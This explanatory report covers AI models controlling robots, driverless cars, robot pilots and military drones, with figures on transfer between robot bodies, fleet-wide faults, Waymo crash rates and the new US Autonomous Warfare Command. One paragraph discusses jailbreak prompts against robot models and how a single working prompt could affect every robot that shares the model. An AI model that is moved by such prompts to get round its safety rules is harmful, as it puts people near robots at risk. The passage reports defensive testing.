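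Small models run faster but contain less knowledge. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions. A VLA that moves a cup well may still be unable to plan how to clear up after dinner, so developers often use a larger, slower model for the planning.

In April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break "clean up the spill" into steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill. The model had enough general knowledge to choose a rag over a placemat, but other software controlled the robot's movements.

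A current example is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"), which Google released in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers give the model a list of tools, which might include a VLA, a navigation program and a web search. The model splits a request into steps and calls the tool for the first one. It then watches live video to judge whether the step has worked, and either retries it or moves on to the next. It can prepare the next step while the robot is carrying out the current one. Below the VLA, an even faster controller moves the joints and keeps a legged robot balanced.

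The planner depends very little on the robot's body. Google has used ER 2 to direct Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, through Spot's own software, and has tested ER 2 with a person operating the robot remotely in place of the VLA. Google has also had a humanoid and a pair of fixed arms share a job.

Recognising when a step is finished is hard. Google's test divided each task into five bands of progress, and ER 2 put video frames in the correct band 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error hardly matters when a robot is tidying toys, but it could make the robot overfill a coffee cup.

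The planner and the body can also come from different companies. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its humanoids for this kind of work, and that Elon Musk has said Grok, his company's language model, will coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots.

### Learning from other robots

Roboticists want to pool data from different robot bodies because demonstrations are slow to collect, and a laboratory with one arm will never have many. Using what was learned on one robot body to control a different one is called cross-embodiment transfer. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration combined recordings from 22 different robots and trained a shared model on them. The shared model beat the laboratory's original method in four of the five settings where the laboratory had little data of its own. It did not do so where data was plentiful, although a much larger model did.

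Google's models have since transferred skills between robots more directly. In September 2025, Gemini Robotics 1.5 applied skills from the two-armed research robot ALOHA 2 to Franka robot arms and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo without further tuning, according to Mezha.Media's *Нова модель Gemini Robotics 1.5 дозволить роботам "гуглити" інформацію в інтернеті*.

Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the same saved version of the network ran both the newer Apollo 2, with two makes of hand, and a pair of Franka arms with simple grippers. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives the success rates.

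| Body | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick objects up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick objects up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick objects up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
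| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The grippers look better than the hands, but they had different tasks, so the table doesn't show which design is better. It does show that one model can be dependable at one task and poor at another that looks almost the same. The clearest example is the light bulb, which the hand can unscrew just by gripping and turning, but can only screw in if it also lines up the thread and presses with about the right force.

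A smaller model in the same family, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that it adapts to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even when the new robot has a very different shape and sensors. The announcement names three such robots but gives no success rates for them, and it doesn't make clear whether 200 examples cover one task or several. By comparison, Physical Intelligence needed 176 demonstrations to teach its robot one sock trick on a body its model had already been trained to control. If 200 examples are enough for a new body and a useful set of tasks, moving the model to a new body now takes little extra training.

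Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November, has the best result outside a laboratory. Apollo 2 robots worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and set them on trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that they succeeded 96% of the time. The head of Apptronik said the models had improved greatly during a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory. In the laboratory, across more than 200 tasks, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% would count as 100%.

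A 4% failure rate means one mistake in every 25 attempts, which is a lot on a car production line. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the DeepMind director Kanishka Rao says closing this gap will be difficult, and Parada says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things. That choice limits how far one model can replace many, because a factory that needs a 99.9% success rate on one job may prefer a model built only for that job.

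Google DeepMind says on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page that the model can control "any type of robot, from bi-arms to full humanoids". Every robot in that range has two arms and works with objects within reach, so these results provide little evidence about whether the same network could also fly a drone.

### General language models at the controls

Another way to put one model in many bodies is to connect a general language model, without robot training, to whatever machine is available. This covers a wider range of bodies. People have used GPT-6 Astra to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, slice cucumbers and drive a car around a car park.

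Two large tests of this approach produced very different results, mainly because they gave the models different amounts of help. In a July 2026 study for Anthropic, Berman and colleagues compared several ways of connecting a model to a robot. The model could command the motors or the gripper directly, write a program to do so, train a new controller by trial and error, or supervise a controller that someone else had trained. In the direct tests, the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed its next command, so its slowness did not count against it.

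Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the simulated humanoid test. Each model had five practice runs at a task, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

| | Berman and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Simulated arm, humanoid and four-legged robot; one real four-legged robot | Simulated humanoid |
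| Balance | Left to the model in the low-level tests | Separate controller |
| The model's output | Direct commands, code, a new controller, or corrections to an existing one | Code |
| Best result | 5.5% of kitchen tasks, with direct control of an arm | 61 of 100 episodes |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The newer models were certainly better, but they also had a balance controller, a chance to practise and different tasks, so the difference between 5.5% and 61% doesn't measure progress between July and November. In the Artificial Analysis test, where conditions were equal, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 61 times, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

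Berman and colleagues' comparison of control methods is more informative than either headline figure. No model got the humanoid up from the floor, but several, using programs they wrote themselves, kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. Small aids made a large difference on the kitchen tasks. Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers gave it a cursor for checking what was at any point in the camera image and how far away it was. Without the cursor, the model could see the plate but could not tell precisely where it was.

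Every language model did much better when it supervised MolmoAct, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, than when it drove the arm directly. But MolmoAct succeeded 86% of the time on these tasks on its own, and every language model that supervised it made it worse. Mythos Preview too often overruled it when leaving it alone would have worked. The best supervisors did help on three new tasks that were outside MolmoAct's training and that it could not do at all, though only Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

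The software between model and machine affects cost as well as success. In Robocurve's bottle experiment, the better controls also cut Astra's average computing bill per attempt from $164.34 to $12.72, according to Laurente-Ticong. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a study by Nvidia and three American universities that also suggests success depends on this software. None of the twelve language models in the study could write robot programs as reliable as a person's in a single attempt, and even the best failed without ready-made functions to build on.

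Researchers disagree about whether general models will eventually make VLAs unnecessary. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden changes. Meanwhile, specialised models are becoming more general. In August, Generalist showed its GEN-1.5 model a block and a bowl with a sheet of paper over it, and the robot removed the paper without being told to. Anthropic's Opus 5 did the same task by controlling a robot directly, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. The layered arrangement still looks more likely to succeed over the next few years.

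### What a new body still requires

However general a model is, someone has to make it work on each particular robot. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, call the distance between a shared model and a working robot the "embodiment gap". They argue that a success rate alone doesn't show this gap. Two systems may both succeed 90% of the time, even though one took an afternoon to get working on the new robot and the other took engineers several months.

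The meaning of an instruction and the plan for carrying it out transfer easily between robot bodies. "Lift the cup" is the same goal for every robot, and every robot must open the cupboard before putting the cup in. Scientific American quotes Benjie Holson, who once doubted that language models were much use to robots, as saying that "ordering the steps is the easy part."

What a model learns about physical contact in one robot body transfers badly to another. A hand with five fingers holds a cup differently from a gripper with two. Two robots given the same command, such as to move the gripper five centimetres to the left, may still push on an object differently. Gao and colleagues add that one arm may be unable to make a movement that another can, and that a picture of a cup shows its shape but leaves its weight and slipperiness uncertain.

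How a robot recovers from failure also depends on its body. A fixed arm that loses its grip can stop where it is and try again, but a walking humanoid has to keep its balance first.

For their survey, Domae and colleagues had three researchers independently sort 21 systems and groups of methods by the stage where most work remained. The stages ran from connecting a plan to the robot's skills, through matching the robot's controls and managing contact and force, to safety and recovery. After the three researchers settled their disagreements, none of the 21 was in the safety and recovery category. Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping safely and recovering after a failure is not yet a central aim of research on these models.

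The sorting was not very consistent. All three researchers agreed on only 10 of the 21, and their kappa was 0.33, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disputes were about whether a method belonged under controls or contact, so they weaken the finding less than it might seem.

The way the methods were categorized is a better reason for caution. The researchers gave each method only one main category, and when a method still needed work on both controls and contact, they chose whichever had to come first. Safety and recovery is the last stage, so a method would tend to be placed there only after it had dealt with most of the earlier ones. The category may be empty partly because current methods get stuck at earlier stages.

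Some developers do work on safe stopping. ER 2 can halt a humanoid when a person comes near and restart it once the area is clear, and Google reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 completed 43% more tasks safely with people nearby. Domae and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which one model produces the movements and a higher-level model decides when to stop. A robot also needs to act safely after an accident, for example by noticing the pieces of a glass it has dropped and not walking through them.

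### When many machines share one model

Real robot fleets can share learning, but it takes several stages, whereas film robots sometimes pass what they learn instantly to all the others. A real robot records what happened, engineers use the recording to train a new version of the model, and they test that version before releasing it. Gao and colleagues note that releasing a version does not by itself put it to work on any robot. Robots can also share learning more quickly through saved files. In the Artificial Analysis test, each scored run began from a copy of the notes and code that the model had saved during practice. An operator could copy such files to a thousand identical robots in minutes, without retraining the model.

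New versions can also lose skills. Berman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but its success rate at getting round invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. This matters little on a single research robot, but if an operator installed the new version across a fleet, every robot would get worse at the same task at once.

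Shared faults change the timing of failures more than their average number. Suppose 1,000 robots each break down on one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about one robot stops each day. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, and the same event triggers it everywhere, all 1,000 robots stop together about once every 1,000 days. The average is the same, but a repair crew sized for one robot a day could not cope with 1,000 at once.

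Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because robots in different places face different conditions. According to Understanding Robots, Fauna Robotics found that its robot could walk on almost every surface except one very rough carpet. Every robot with the same walking software would probably trip on that carpet, but few of them would walk on it on the same day. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines shut down while crouching because a chip had shifted out of place. Other companies' robots would not inherit that hardware fault by running the same model.

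A model's errors in perception and planning, however, can carry over from one body to another, because those abilities transfer best. When Berman and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast look for a table, it detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent a four-legged robot charging at the glass until someone stopped it. The same mistake could just as easily send a wheeled robot or a humanoid into the door. Since several manufacturers may buy their planning model from one supplier, a fault could appear in robots that have no mechanical parts in common.

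People can exploit a shared fault deliberately. A jailbreak is an instruction worded to get round an AI system's safety rules. Google has published 1,500 such prompts for robots. With its Gemini 4 Argon model checking the robot's decisions, the system resisted 98.8% of such attempts according to UA.News, or 99.5% according to Infobae. At those rates, roughly 8 to 18 of 1,500 prompts would work. Anyone who finds a working prompt can try it on every robot that uses the same model. One correction can also protect all the robots that install it.

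How quickly an operator can withdraw a bad model depends on where it runs. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so replacing it changes the behaviour of every connected robot. The same would be true of networked equipment in a building. With On-Device 2, each machine has its own copy that keeps working without a connection, and someone has to update or switch off each one.

No single robot in such a fleet is "the AI", and a single robot may contain several AI systems. A humanoid could have a planner from one company, a VLA from another and a balance controller from its manufacturer. After an accident, an investigator would learn very little from the robot's serial number without the version numbers of all three.

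## Vehicles and aircraft that operate themselves

An engineer can make an ordinary car drive itself either by seating a humanoid robot at the wheel of the unmodified car, or by connecting a computer to the steering and brakes and mounting sensors on the outside. The companies that run driverless taxis have built the controls into the car. A rough cost comparison explains their choice and shows when a robot driver would be better value.

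### A humanoid at the wheel

A humanoid robot in the driver's seat sees the road from about where a person would. The pillars beside the windscreen block part of its view, and it needs mirrors to see behind. Sensors built into the car can go on the roof and at the corners, where they have a clear view all round. Engineers could send pictures from outside cameras to the humanoid, but they would then have done much of the work of converting the car to drive itself.

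The humanoid also brakes later. A car's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second), with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 14 metres for either driver. If a built-in computer needs 0.3 seconds to notice a child in the road and apply the brakes, the car stops in 18 metres. A humanoid may notice the child just as quickly, but it then has to move a foot from one pedal to the other. If that takes another 0.2 seconds, the car travels almost three metres further. A robot that kept one foot on each pedal would lose less.

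A 70-kilogram humanoid driver would add only 3.5% to the weight of a two-tonne car, but it would also take up a seat. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, has two seats, so a humanoid driver would leave room for only one passenger.

The cost of conversion depends mostly on how many identical vehicles there are:

cost per vehicle = E/n + R

The cost of converting a vehicle to operate itself includes parts and labour, plus a share of the cost of designing and testing the conversion for that model. Suppose design and testing cost $10 million per model, and parts and labour cost $20,000 per vehicle. Converting 10,000 identical taxis would cost $21,000 each, while converting ten cranes of a rare model would cost just over $1 million each. A $50,000 humanoid robot that could operate either machine would cost more than converting a taxi but far less than converting a crane. The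 robot could also move between machines, so a contractor with 20 old vehicles who never runs more than two at once would need two robots instead of 20 conversions.

These calculations make the humanoid look better than it is, because they assume it can already drive. It needs the same software as a driverless car to understand the road, plus the skill to handle a wheel and switches. Someone would also have to test it in each kind of vehicle.

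### Pibot, the humanoid pilot

A robot driver makes more sense in aircraft, because they stay in service for decades and regulators must approve changes to them. The world has hundreds of thousands of planes, counting private ones, and Freethink's *A robot pilot is ready to fly a real plane* describes converting a large share of them to fly themselves as a huge and expensive job. A team led by David Hyunchul Shim at KAIST, a South Korean technical university, is developing Pibot, a humanoid robot that sits in the pilot's seat and works the ordinary controls.

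Pibot, a humanoid robot pilot, takes its procedures from aircraft manuals written for people. According to Min (2023) in *Meet 'Pibot,' the humanoid robot that can safely pilot an airplane*, it can also memorise every Jeppesen navigation chart, which no human pilot can do. Any flight computer can store the charts too, so this advantage comes from software and doesn't require a humanoid body.

According to KAIST's *Humanoid Robot Pilot PIBOT Wins Best Paper Award*, South Korea's defence research agency has supported Pibot, a humanoid robot pilot, since 2021 with about 5.7 billion won (roughly $4 million) over five years. The second version, in development since 2024, has a more humanlike build and joints. Pibot has flown a simulator and worked the stick and instruments of a real KLA-100 light aircraft, but the university does not report that it has flown one. The team also wants to adapt the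 technology to ground vehicles and ships.

An early Pibot, a small humanoid that KAIST tested in 2014, received its speed, position and angle directly from the simulator and used its camera for tasks such as finding the runway, according to Vision Systems Design's *Vision-guided robot learning to fly real airplanes* (2014). It therefore avoided one of the hardest parts of the job, which is reading the dials by eye. A robot in an unmodified cockpit has to do this, and it can misread them.

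Other robot pilots are not human-shaped. New Atlas lists several, including CARNAC, a US Air Force project for a drop-in system to fly unmodified aircraft, and ROBOpilot, which made a two-hour maiden flight in 2019. ROBOpilot replaced the pilot's seat and used motors and a mechanical arm to work the controls. The need to automate older aircraft is therefore a reason to build a removable robot pilot, but that robot does not need a head or legs.

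Small aircraft can also have built-in controls. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a two-seat Challenger 2 aeroplane with autonomous flight software from Ribbit. A safety pilot on board could switch off the software and take manual control, and on other flights a pilot on the ground could take over. In a plane this small, a humanoid would take up one of the two seats and a good part of the payload.

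### How a driverless car decides what to do

A driverless taxi repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. It perceives. Cameras record colour and shape, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar builds a three-dimensional picture from laser pulses. Neural networks find the cars, people and traffic lights in this data, and the software works out the taxi's own position by comparing its surroundings with a stored map.
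2. It predicts. For each moving object, a model produces several possible paths over the next few seconds and a probability for each.
3. It plans. The software generates many possible paths for the taxi and scores them for risk, traffic law, progress and comfort.
4. It acts. A controller turns the best path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Suppose a cyclist near a self-driving taxi is approaching a parked van. The cyclist will probably stop behind the van, but the prediction model gives a 5% chance of a swerve into the taxi's lane. The planner slows the taxi because a one-in-twenty risk of hitting someone is far worse than losing a few seconds. When the cyclist looks over one shoulder and moves out, the probabilities change and the planner scores the possible paths again.

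Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses all three kinds of sensor. Tesla relies on cameras. It trains a neural network to turn images into driving commands with fewer separate stages, much as a vision-language-action model does for a robot arm.

A driving system, like a robot model, can move to a new body with some extra work. Waymo's cars have mostly been Jaguars, and in July the company announced that it was testing its latest system in the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. The Ioniq 5 differs in size, turning circle and brakes, but it is still a four-wheeled car on the same streets, so the change is much smaller than moving from a robot arm to a humanoid.

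### Remote helpers

The software still can't handle some situations, such as a police officer directing traffic around a burst water main. A Waymo car can then send its camera images and a question to a person in an operations centre, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path round the obstruction. The car still drives itself and checks the suggestion against its own sensors.

This differs from teleoperation, in which the distant person steers. A stationary car can wait several seconds for advice, but with a half-second delay in remote steering, a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels seven metres before the operator's correction arrives. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and questions whether the service deserves to be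 called autonomous. Motorhead is a pseudonymous critic of the company, and five cases are weak evidence of how often operators step in when nothing goes wrong.

California publishes better figures for Waymo. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so twice as much driving would need about twice as many helpers unless the software improves.

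Averages also hide sudden peaks in requests for confirmation, just as they hide peaks caused by faults in a shared model. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. So many Waymo cars requested confirmation at once that some waited too long for an answer and blocked junctions.

### How large the driverless fleets are

Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, puts the new total at 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Herger adds that Waymo keeps its exact fleet size secret.

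Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, covered 30 cities in October, with commercial service in Shenzhen and Dubai and tests in London and Hong Kong (Baidu, 2026). Tesla's fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The count comes from Robotaxi Tracker, which combines public records with sightings.

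| Service | Reach | Latest measure of activity | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 or 14 US cities | 1.53 million rides in California in September | 271.3 million driverless miles to June |
| Apollo Go | 30 cities worldwide | 3.2 million driverless rides from January to March | 390 million km (242 million miles) to October |
| Tesla | Mainly Texas and Florida | More than 1,300 vehicles | 10 million miles to December |

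The distances are not equivalent, because Waymo's figure covers only miles without a human driver, while Apollo Go's includes supervised driving, which made up about a third of its total in May, according to Baidu. Kothari could not establish whether Tesla's total includes supervised miles. Figures for the most recent quarter, July to September, give a clearer comparison of the two largest services. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres worldwide, while Waymo's drove 54 million in California alone.

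Hubbard calculates that Waymo's taxis drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier, perhaps because the fleet grew faster than demand. Putting a humanoid robot in the driver's seat would not reduce that share.

Long-distance trucks need sensors that can identify hazards from much further away than a city taxi's do, because a loaded truck travelling at 105 kilometres an hour and slowing by 4 metres per second squared needs well over 100 metres to stop. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. Driverless trucks were easier to introduce in mines, which have private roads where managers decide who else may drive. Giant ore trucks have driven themselves at a Chilean copper mine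 since 2008.

### Driverless cars and human drivers compared

Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison with human drivers in July, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates. The table lists these rates alongside Waymo's own comparison and the collisions it reported to California.

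| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact, however minor (California, July–September 2026) | 6.0 | No comparable figure |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo takes its own crash data from federally required reports and its data on human drivers from police records in the same cities. It removes motorways from the human data and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The largest reduction is at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 15. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 169 and 88. A careful computer can avoid hitting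 the car in front but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. The IIHS results fit this explanation. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into theirs only 40% less often, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

Unreported crashes are a weakness in the comparison. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, rather than the 82% it reports.

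Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and warning systems. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles therefore also compared them with recent cars that have modern driver aids. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the recent cars, so the age of the vehicles explains very little of the difference.

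The figures for the worst crashes rest on small numbers. Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a 95% reduction that is too large to be luck. But deaths are so rare that nobody can yet measure how much the cars reduce them. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three over Waymo's entire distance. The results also exclude motorways, which Waymo's taxis now use.

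The IIHS study also found large differences between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. For San Francisco, Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures differ partly because injury crashes fell more than minor ones. Some of the difference may also come from the weighting, which assumes that human drivers in the districts Waymo serves crash more often than those in the city as a whole. The IIHS method has a weakness too, because researchers had to judge which of 736 collisions a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept only 22%.

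Even so, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews earlier research that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the estimate has hardly changed over a distance 38 times as long. However, the average driver is not a very demanding standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

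None of this applies to other companies' software. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The system showed 6 of the 14 skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

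Apollo Go's record is harder to judge. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, described the service as about ten times as safe as human drivers. In August, Baidu published a rate of one airbag deployment per 14.4 million driverless kilometres, or 0.11 per million miles, but gave no human rate for comparison. Baidu's rate is less than half of Waymo's 0.29 if it counts airbags in any vehicle involved, but about twice Waymo's 0.05 if it counts only airbags in its own cars. Traffic in Wuhan and Phoenix also differs, so knowing which airbags Baidu counts would still not settle which service is safer.

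Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. Human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses for them in Austin. But AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* notes that Tesla's total excludes miles with a safety monitor on board, and that the driverless cars keep to slow streets and car parks. Across the 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal file, the median speed just before impact was one mile an hour. Tesla has withheld the written accounts of some test-car crashes as confidential.

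### From autopilot to chosen mission

Aircraft had automatic controls long before cars did. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in 1914, taking both hands off the controls as the plane flew past a crowd in France. News reports now use "autonomous" for anything from a modern autopilot to a weapon that finds its own target, so it helps to ask which decisions a person still makes.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | What the aircraft does | Typical examples |
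|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autopilot | The route and height | Follows them by fixed rules | Airliners; most farm drones |
| Remote piloting | Every turn | Obeys commands sent from a distance | Most small attack drones in Ukraine |
| AI completes part of a flight | The task or target | Finds its way, avoids obstacles or makes the final approach | Some delivery drones; newer attack drones; uncrewed combat aircraft |
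| AI chooses the mission | At most a broad aim | Decides where to go and why | None that any air force has announced |

Farm and delivery drones fly themselves, but a person chooses their tasks. A farm drone needs little intelligence. The farmer marks the edges of a field, and the drone flies up and down it by satellite positioning, spraying as it goes. The leading manufacturer, DJI of China, estimated that about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use at the end of 2024. A delivery drone has a harder task at the end of its route, where it may have to find a clear patch of garden and avoid a washing line. Zipline, a drone delivery company that began by carrying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, made its millionth delivery in April 2024.

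The war in Ukraine has made drones one of the main weapons of a large army. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) estimates that they account for about 70% of Russian casualties. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. The pilot of such a drone steers it by hand, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera, so few of these drones are bodies for an AI system in any important sense.

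Radio jamming is shifting some control of drones from pilots to software. When a jammer cuts the link to a remotely piloted drone, often in the last few hundred metres, the drone is lost. One remedy is to replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that trails behind the drone. Another is to have the pilot pick a target while the link still works, then let image-recognition software steer the drone towards it.

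Uncrewed combat aircraft each use more AI, but there are far fewer of them. In 2023 the US Air Force had AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and never had to take over. Two jets without cockpits, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. The air force intends such aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out tasks that people assign. In 2023 it assumed a fleet of 1,000 for planning purposes.

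A weapon can be autonomous without sophisticated software. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, and Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, fits that definition. It circles over an area, detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives on it. People decide where and when to launch it, but not which radar it hits. An aircraft with much more advanced software does not meet the definition if a person still has to choose its targets.

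### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous machines. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The country has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of operation. It last added one in 2019, for space.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets the timetable for the command. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should start operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to work with industry to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems while "winning the cost exchange".

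The cost-exchange ratio compares what each side spends with the value of what it destroys. Suppose a drone costs $500 and only one in 100 destroys an armoured vehicle worth $3 million. The attacker spends $50,000 for each vehicle destroyed, a sixtieth of what the defender loses. The defender is at a disadvantage even when most drones fail, and does worse still if it shoots them down with missiles that cost $100,000 each.

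Commentators disagree on whether the command needs new legislation. Vincent writes that a statute must authorise it. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, but that special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Senate's armed services committee has proposed a similar command with more limited powers to buy equipment.

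Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) describes an order of 1 October that prioritises autonomous systems for use by fiscal year 2028. They include artillery and missiles, combat vehicles, supply boats, machines that clear minefields, and drones and robots that accompany crewed vehicles. The list is organised by military task, and nothing on it requires a human shape.

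### Why a car stays a car

A machine that takes over kitchen work needs something like hands to lift and scrub pans, but driving requires little physical work from a person. The engine moves the car and the brakes stop it, while the driver's arms and legs only pass on decisions. In many modern cars, the accelerator pedal is a sensor that sends an electrical signal to the motor. A humanoid robot driving one of these cars would turn an electronic command into a foot movement, which the pedal would turn back into an electronic signal.

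The rest of a vehicle's shape depends on where it travels and what it carries. A plane needs wings whoever flies it, and a truck needs wheels and a large cargo space. Taking out the crew changes the design only by removing things. A combat aircraft without a pilot needs no canopy, oxygen supply or ejection seat, and it can make turns that would knock a person unconscious. Its commander can also accept losing it. Putting a humanoid robot in the cockpit would bring back most of the weight and space that the designers had saved.

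Military needs change too quickly for one general-purpose body to meet them. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes the defence secretary as saying that Ukraine's lesson "is not that one type of drone wins wars" but that forces must be able to adapt. Drone makers can adapt by changing an antenna or a battery within weeks. Small drones are also so cheap and simple that designing a new one costs little.

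Automating an existing vehicle leaves some of the driver's work undone. Drivers also load vans, chain down cargo, change tyres and help passengers with wheelchairs. A driverless van can bring a washing machine to the right address, but it can't carry the machine up the front steps.

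## Buildings, power grids, warehouses and laboratories under AI control

When an AI system runs fixed infrastructure, such as a building, power grid, factory or data centre, its body is the instruments it reads and the equipment it controls, though few people would call the result a robot. This body is more spread out than that of a driverless car, whose computer sits within a few metres of everything it controls. An office block may have thermometers in its ceilings, valves in its basement and fans on its roof, while a grid has meters and switches across a whole country.

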